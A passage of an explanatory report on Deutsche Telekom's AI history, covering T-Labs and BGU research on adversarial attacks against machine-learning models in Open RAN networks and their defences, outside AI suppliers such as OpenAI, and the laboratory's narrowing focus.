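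Wisselink (2025), a product manager at Telekom's IT services arm, writes in *More than technology* that by October 2025 the assessment had become compulsory for all of the company's AI systems. Wisselink adds that the company records and reviews all AI models and uses centrally. A central register helps the company know which models there are to test. Wisselink also admits that deep neural networks remain difficult to explain.

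Other parts of the system rely on personal judgement. Detecon's *Digital ethics framework for Deutsche Telekom* mentions self-assessments among the tools that the consulting subsidiary helped develop. Deutsche Telekom's *A look at our action areas* asks employees whether they would regret a decision to use AI if it appeared in the newspaper, and how they would act if it affected someone they cared about. Such questions can stop a bad project early, but they cannot reveal a bias that a model has picked up unnoticed from its training data.

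### Machine learning in the radio network

T-Labs and BGU also studied attacks on models, this time in Telekom's core business. A radio access network, made up of antennas and the equipment that processes their signals, connects phones to the rest of a mobile network. Operators have traditionally bought this equipment as a package from one manufacturer. In February 2018, Deutsche Telekom, AT&T, China Mobile, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance to change this. In an Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN), parts from different makers work together, and software, including machine learning, controls them.

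In *Evaluating the Security of Open Radio Access Networks*, Mimran, Bitton and colleagues (2022) examined the security of the whole design and identified five areas of risk: the cellular infrastructure, the open architecture, cloud technology, machine learning and 5G itself. Because the software was incomplete and changed quickly, they worked from design documents and did not propose specific countermeasures. They argued that flaws are easier to correct at that stage.

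Habler, Bitton and colleagues then concentrated on the models and did propose remedies in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022). Heiko Lehmann of T-Labs co-authored both papers. Ben-Gurion University lists a peer-reviewed journal version of the second, published in April 2025.

Where a model runs depends on how fast it has to respond. O-RAN has a slower controller for decisions that can take more than a second and a faster one for decisions within 10 milliseconds to a second. Units nearer the antennas can run trained models for even quicker decisions. A typical task is traffic steering, which means choosing the antenna cell that serves each phone. One model identifies phones with unusually poor service, another predicts how good their service would be in neighbouring cells, and the software switches a phone to another cell if the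 change is worthwhile.

Habler and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access:

- **A phone or other connected device** can change the signals it sends and observe which cell serves it, but cannot see inside the model.
- **The developer of an O-RAN application** controls that application and may therefore have access to a model or its data.
- **A supplier of the underlying software or hardware** can potentially reach every application that runs on it.
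- **A supplier of data or finished models** can tamper with them before the operator receives them.

The suppliers need not be dishonest. Criminals or a hostile state could break into a supplier's systems first and reach the operator from there.

The possible effects go well beyond a wrong prediction:

| Attack class | Possible effect in a mobile network |
|---|---|
| Evasion | The model classifies an excellent signal as poor |
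| Model corruption | The model sends all phones to the same cell |
| Membership inference | An outsider learns that a certain phone used a certain cell |
| Property inference | An outsider learns the average service quality of phones or cells |
| Data reconstruction | An outsider recovers the times when a phone had poor service |
| Model extraction | A competitor or attacker obtains a working copy of the model |
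| Resource exhaustion | The model takes too long to respond |

To show that the danger was real, Habler and colleagues carried out an evasion attack on the traffic-steering software in O-RAN's open reference version. They played a phone owner who gets good service but makes the signal look poor to the model. Many such phones could flood the operator with false alarms and waste capacity on needless switching. The attack succeeded in the one case they illustrate, but they give no success rate. The software was also incomplete, the data came from a simulator, and the team altered recorded measurements rather than real radio signals. The demonstration shows that the model has a weakness, but not whether someone with a phone could exploit it.

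### Remedies and their costs

Habler and colleagues group the remedies by where they apply. Operators can clean or vary the data, train the model to resist attacks, protect the privacy of data and models, or add a second model that looks for suspicious inputs. Adversarial training, the main defence in the 2019 T-Labs chapter, is one of fourteen options.

A mobile network limits the choice of defences, because one that slows down the fast controller may do more harm than the attack. In one study that Habler and colleagues cite, removing suspicious training examples made a model 10% more robust, but accuracy fell by 1 to 3% and training took five times as long. The extra training time is tolerable in the slower controller. Encrypted computation protects the data well but needs far more computing power. A hidden watermark helps the owner recognise a stolen copy of a model but does not prevent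 the theft.

Operators also need to know which threat to deal with first. Habler and colleagues offer a tool that calculates

*risk = effectiveness of the attack × impact × likelihood*.

The user answers questions about the model, its data and the attacker. The likelihood of an attack is the average score of the capabilities it requires. For traffic steering, the highest risk came from phones that corrupt the model by feeding false measurements into its training data.

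Averaging the scores is questionable. If an attack requires four capabilities and the attacker fully has three but lacks the fourth, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the tool gives a likelihood of 0.75 even though the attack is impossible. Multiplying the scores would give 0. The top result for traffic steering is an attack that requires detailed knowledge of the model, which a phone's owner would not normally have. The team generously assumed that the attacker could get it because O-RAN is open. An operator that trains its own model and keeps it private would face a lower risk. The tool is best treated as an orderly list of questions, and its rankings as a starting point for discussion.

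Other researchers later supplied the missing measurements. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a test network with real radio transmissions at two American universities. Their two models detected whether a jammer was disturbing the network. A malicious application on the fast controller then made small changes to the models' input data. One model's accuracy fell from 98% to 0%, and the other's from 97.9% to 3.7%. Network performance also worsened.

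The attacker in this experiment corresponds to the application developer in the T-Labs and BGU analysis, so the results strongly support that part of the analysis. They provide no evidence about attacks from a phone, which has much less access. Chiejina and colleagues also tested distillation, one of the remedies listed earlier, in which a second model learns from the outputs of the first and becomes less sensitive to small changes. It restored accuracy to 96% and 98.3%, better than adversarial training under the same time limits. However, an attacker who knows about the defence may look for a way around it, and Habler and colleagues warn that models with a related defence, gradient masking, often remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

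### What became of the toolkit

T-Labs and BGU do not seem to have released the toolkit they announced in 2019, and it is unclear whether they finished it for internal use. Separate projects covered parts of the idea, with BENN providing a bias test and the O-RAN tool covering robustness and privacy. But the O-RAN tool works from a user's answers about a model, whereas the original plan was to test the model itself. Two products suggested in 2019 do not appear to have reached the market: a "virus scanner" for AI systems in operation and a binding report on a model's quality.

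## Outside AI suppliers and a narrower laboratory, 2022 to 2026

While T-Labs and BGU were studying attacks on O-RAN, Deutsche Telekom was moving responsibility for its other AI work away from the laboratory. Claudia Pohlink, who had led the T-Labs AI team, left for the railway company Deutsche Bahn, and Jan Hofmann succeeded her as Telekom's head of AI. TelcoTitans' *All Claudia Pohlink articles* dates the news to January 2022, during a wider reshuffle of the company's technology managers. TelcoTitans' *DT moves AI beyond the lab with new lead* presents the appointment as a sign of a broader approach that emphasized voice technology more where it would help the business.

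### New units for AI

Hofmann came from the product side. He had worked in corporate strategy and video advertising before taking charge of AI products in the Technology & Innovation division in 2015, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Jan Hofmann*. It is unclear whether the rest of Pohlink's team stayed at T-Labs. The laboratory was still doing some AI work of its own at about that time. TelcoTitans' *All Telekom Innovation Laboratories (T-Labs) articles* lists a project with Merantix Labs, a language-processing specialist, to build a detector for deepfaked voices.

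In 2023 Telekom created two units to apply generative AI (models that produce text, images or speech). The AI Competence Center brings together the heads of AI from across the group and advises Telekom's own teams. If one of the center's applications can work on a larger scale, the AI Factory at T-Systems, Telekom's IT services arm, takes it over and expands it.

T-Labs does not appear in this account of how an idea becomes a product. The Competence Center also advises on ethical and secure use of AI, which is close to the subject of the toolkit that T-Labs planned in 2019, but Telekom does not mention technical tests as part of this work. T-Labs kept its research on networks and its university contacts. T-Labs' *Research Cooperation* says that the laboratory handles research partnerships for the whole company and helps apply for public funding and draft agreements with universities.

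By September 2026 Telekom had a chief AI officer, Kartik Sheth. TelcoTitans' *Deutsche Telekom Peoplewatch* reported that Telekom had handed its "AI product remit" to a former manager of the Indian operator Airtel, who is probably Sheth.

### The decision not to build language models alone

Deutsche Telekom's *Shape, take responsibility, act* rules out developing large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, "on its own". Under an approach it calls "Taking, Shaping, and Making", the company takes some models from partners as they are, adapts others, and makes its own tools where it needs something specific. The words "on its own" do not rule out joint development, and Telekom has founded an alliance with the operators e&, Singtel and SK Telecom to work on AI models.

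Relying on outside AI suppliers is a reasonable choice for a network operator. Training a leading model is expensive, and Telekom would have had to compete with companies that do little else. This reliance also resembles Telekom's dependence on equipment makers before it founded T-Labs.

### The OpenAI partnership

Telekom's most prominent AI supplier is OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Bringing powerful AI to millions across Europe with Deutsche Telekom* announced the partnership on 9 December 2025. Fulde's *OpenAI and Deutsche Telekom launch collaboration to deliver powerful new AI products* describes a multi-year agreement that mainly covers ChatGPT Enterprise for Telekom's staff, early access to an alpha-phase model, and joint development of products for customers. The first pilots were due in early 2026. Abdurazak Mudesir, then the board member for product and technology,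 said it was "not a typical vendor relationship".

Seven months later, de Looper (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network*, reported that the partnership had moved from pilot to production in four areas: live calls, network automation, customer care and internal tools. OpenAI's *How Deutsche Telekom is rewiring telecommunications with AI* (2026), published four days earlier, supports this only in part:

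| Area | OpenAI's account in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal tools | Staff use ChatGPT Enterprise; ChatGPT and the programming interface have more than 50,000 monthly users |
| Customer care | An early area of investment, but still at an early stage |
| Live calls | Telekom is "exploring" translation, assistance and summaries with several models |
| Network operations | Telekom adjusts the mobile network in real time with AI from "various partners" |

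The evidence of production use is therefore strong for internal tools and weaker for other uses. OpenAI did not claim credit for work on the network, though it would have had good reason to if its models were running there.

Telekom has more than 200,000 employees, so 50,000 ChatGPT users would be at most a quarter of them, and someone who opens ChatGPT once a month may count as a user. OpenAI also reports that use of AI tools rose by 546% from the beginning of 2026, to about six and a half times its earlier level. But the rollout had only just begun in January, so the starting point was probably low. Neither figure shows whether employees worked better or faster.

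Renting a model also limits how a company can test it. Telekom's software sends requests to OpenAI's models through an interface and receives answers, but its engineers cannot inspect the models themselves, much like the black-box attacker in the 2019 T-Labs chapter.

### Other suppliers

The laboratory's 2005 plan included voice interfaces, but the assistant for ordinary phone calls that Telekom announced in early 2026 uses voice models from ElevenLabs, an AI speech company. A customer says "Hey Magenta" during a call, and the assistant translates, answers questions or summarises the conversation. It runs in the network, so the customer needs no app or special phone. The technology company Radisys integrated it into the network, according to *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network* (Fulde, 2026). Telekom promised the service to customers in Germany during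 2026 and up to 50 languages within twelve months.

Voice AI Notes, a related service for small businesses, sends the user a summary after a call with the agreed tasks and appointments. Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral AI, writes the summaries, and AudioCodes supplies the link between the mobile network and the AI (Deutsche Telekom, 2026). Telekom runs the service in its own T Cloud, deletes the recording, transcript and summary once it has sent the summary, and does not train models on the calls. The mobile version became available on 5 October 2026. From 2027, the service should also be able to open a service ticket or create a customer record automatically, based on the outcome of a call.

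Telekom developed RAN Guardian, an AI agent for its radio network, with Google Cloud. An agent is a program that carries out several steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions at each one. TelecomTV's *DT teams up with OpenAI to develop new services* reports that RAN Guardian was already running in the live network when the OpenAI deal was announced. T-Labs' O-RAN research also covers radio networks, so this is the closest an outside supplier has come to the laboratory's own field.

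None of these suppliers is known to have replaced a T-Labs product. The clearest replacement is of a much older technology, the recorded menus on customer-service lines, which AI agents are taking over, according to Sheth's account in *'It's goosebumps'* (Dina, 2026). When Telekom introduces an agent for a new type of call, the agent handles at most 20% of those calls at first. This rises to 40% within a couple of months, and then progress slows. Sheth described everything above 80% as "really, really hard", because the remaining calls combine several problems and need an experienced person. He did not name the supplier of the agents.

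Sheth also said that his teams once set goals by counting new features but now use evals, which are repeatable tests of how well an AI system performs. A goal might be to raise a voice-quality score from 70 to 75. This is the clearest sign that Telekom's product teams test AI systematically, but the example concerns quality and does not show whether they also test for bias or resistance to attack, as T-Labs had proposed.

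### What Telekom still builds

Most of what Telekom builds itself lies between the outside models and its customers. T-Systems has a set of tools called AI Foundation Services and an LLM Hub, a layer through which applications reach language models. Such a layer can make it easier to change suppliers, since the applications do not have to deal with each model directly. Telecompaper's *T-Systems introduces own AI chat assistant* describes one product based on these tools, a website assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which bases its answer on them. The operator can update the documents without retraining the model.

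In February 2026, Deutsche Telekom also opened a data centre for industrial AI in Munich with partners including Nvidia, SAP and Siemens. The company calls the centre an "AI factory", a name it shares with the separate T-Systems team of 2023, and says the centre has increased Germany's AI computing power by 50%.

Telekom explained its wider plans at its first AI investor day, in Bonn on 5 October 2026. The chief executive, Tim Höttges, predicted that AI would bring in more than €1 billion of additional revenue outside the United States by 2030. Morris (2026), in *DT’s CEO spies €1bn+ in near-term AI revenues*, adds that the company expects AI services for business customers to grow from €250 million in 2026 to €800 million in 2030. Höttges also promised data centres for inference (running trained models) within the telephone network's infrastructure. Telecompaper's *Deutsche Telekom wil 'Leading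 AI Telco' worden met forse impact op efficiency* describes the strategy as a redesign of the whole company that will affect costs and efficiency more than revenue.

The agenda in Deutsche Telekom's *AI Investor Day* (2026) shows which executives are now responsible for AI at the company. The head of the German business presented AI in networks, the head of the European business presented customer service, and the head of T-Systems presented services for companies. Sheth shared a session with the head of human resources. T-Labs had no session of its own, even in the part on networks, which included RAN Guardian and a second automation system, MINDR. Telekom was therefore not presenting T-Labs as the source of its AI, though the laboratory may still be important to the company, since investor events naturally favour products over research.

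### The laboratory's current research

T-Labs now lists three subjects: 6G networks, the "AI-native telco", and quantum research for telecommunications. In 2017 its AI research was general and included marketing models and television recommendations, but it now focuses on running and protecting networks.

6G is the next generation of mobile networks, and the industry is still working out its standards. "AI-native" means that engineers design AI into the network from the start instead of adding it later. In February 2026 Telekom and its American subsidiary T-Mobile US founded a joint 6G Innovation Hub, based at T-Labs in Berlin and at T-Mobile's laboratory in Bellevue, near Seattle. Their main interest is "physical AI", systems such as robots and vehicles that act on the physical world and may need an answer from the network within a fixed time. The partners also want the network to infer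 what a customer is trying to achieve and to send information in a form that preserves its meaning. So far this is mostly a vision. As proof that it can work, Deutsche Telekom (2026) cites T-Mobile's live translation and Telekom's own AI call agent, apparently the assistant built with ElevenLabs. That shows the company can fit an outside model into its network, which is useful but much less than designing a network around AI.

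The digital twin, a more concrete project, is a detailed software copy of the telephone network in which engineers can try out changes without risking anyone's service. For example, Telekom already lets radio cells go to sleep when demand is low. In a twin, engineers could switch off a cell, simulate an unexpected crowd and see whether the neighbouring cells cope. T-Labs' *Network Security* attributes the need for a twin to the rise of O-RAN, which makes networks too complex for traditional engineering methods to predict their behaviour well. T-Labs (2025) mentions resource and energy use as questions for the twin, and also plans to use generative AI for network security. The twin's value depends on how closely it matches the real network, and T-Labs gives no figure for that.

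Anomaly detection continues the work that began with the honeypots. A model learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything that departs from it, so it can in principle detect an attack nobody has seen before. Deutsche Telekom says its networks face more than 30,000 attacks a day and describes AI services that scan the internet for signs that attacks are being prepared.

The difficulty is that attacks are rare compared with normal traffic. Suppose that 100 of every million connections are attacks, and that a detector catches 99% of them but also raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless connections. It then reports 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless connections, and the share of alarms that are real is only

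*99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%*.

A detector that seems excellent could therefore raise more alarms than people can check. Telekom credits T-Labs with better protection but publishes neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, and both are needed to judge how good the system is.

The quantum research has moved furthest from AI. PlanQK looked for ways to use quantum computers on planning problems, but the Quantum Lab, which opened in Berlin in 2023, concentrates on communication. In a field trial in the city, T-Labs teleported quantum states over 30 kilometres, transferring the state of one particle to another without sending the particle itself. The average fidelity, a measure of how well the result matches the original, was 90%. Measuring a single qubit in an unknown state and sending the result as ordinary data can achieve an average fidelity of at most two thirds.

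T-Labs also looks for ideas outside the company through the T Challenge, a competition that Telekom runs with T-Mobile US. The 2022 round was about shopping with immersive technology. The 2026 round was about AI for network operators, and a team from Stanford University won it, according to T-Labs' *T Challenge 2026 Pitch & Award Event* (2026). The current round, on "connected intelligence", is open to researchers, developers and start-ups until 9 January 2027.

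### Three hundred people or forty

An older company profile lists "300+ international experts and scientists" at T-Labs. The laboratory now reports "40+" researchers, scientists and corporate experts. Taken at face value, these figures mean it has lost more than four fifths of its people.

The two figures probably do not count the same people. Deutsche Telekom gives the higher figure for five sites: Berlin, Darmstadt, Beersheba, Budapest and Vienna. Its profile is undated but describes the three core fields that T-Labs adopted in 2017. Most of the staff at Beersheba worked for the university, and the laboratory's own count for 2011 also combined researchers with Telekom experts, so the total of 300 very likely included many university employees. The lower figure may cover only the core team in Berlin, but T-Labs does not define it either.

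Even so, the laboratory has almost certainly shrunk. If the current figure covers only Telekom's own employees, their number has fallen by roughly three quarters from the 180 Telekom experts of 2011. If it also includes university researchers, the fall is steeper.

The university partnerships have continued. T-Labs still names TU Berlin and BGU among its key partners, and in 2025 its team page included Jean-Pierre Seifert and Axel Küpper from Berlin and Yuval Elovici from Beersheba. The most recent dated evidence is from June 2026, when Berlin University Alliance's *AI in Industry* (2026) listed Küpper under both TU Berlin and T-Labs. His new project with the University of Oxford and Siemens concerns a decentralised memory that lets companies share AI-generated knowledge while keeping control of their own data. The project is small, with TU Berlin dividing €80,000 among its researchers in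 four such teams. These joint affiliations show that people still work across the two institutions, but they don't establish whether T-Labs keeps its original legal status as an affiliated institute, which it mentions only in connection with its founding.

### Why the laboratory became narrower

The best-documented explanation is that Telekom gave responsibility for AI to the units that sell products and run services. Hofmann's appointment, the two units of 2023 and the speakers at the investor day all fit this explanation, but they show only where Telekom placed new AI work. There is little evidence that existing projects or staff moved out of T-Labs, apart from the post of head of AI.

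T-Labs also specialised. After Alex Choi left the company, Petr Ledl, an expert in radio networks, took over the laboratory with a brief to deal with "complex technology concepts in the area of mobile networks". Its current subjects closely match that brief. The transfer to product units suits this specialisation, since a laboratory that no longer has to find uses for AI across the whole company can concentrate on networks.

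The decline in headcount suggests cuts at T-Labs, but no source reports redundancies or a smaller budget, and some of the decline may come from a different way of counting. The patent totals do not suggest a collapse. Telekom credited the laboratory with 1,600 patents in November 2024, and T-Labs now reports more than 1,800 since 2004. However, the two totals may follow different rules, and a patent often arrives years after the research behind it, so a recent cut would barely affect them yet.

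No source shows that the supplier deals caused any of this, and the dates make the OpenAI deal an unlikely cause. Hofmann's appointment came almost four years before that deal, and the new AI units more than two years before. By November 2024 T-Labs had settled on quantum networks, network security, the digital twin and a general search for new technology. Earlier suppliers may have had some influence, and Telekom's general preference for partners could explain both the deals and the smaller role of its own laboratory. But there is no sign that T-Labs was building a large language model that OpenAI or Mistral could have made redundant.
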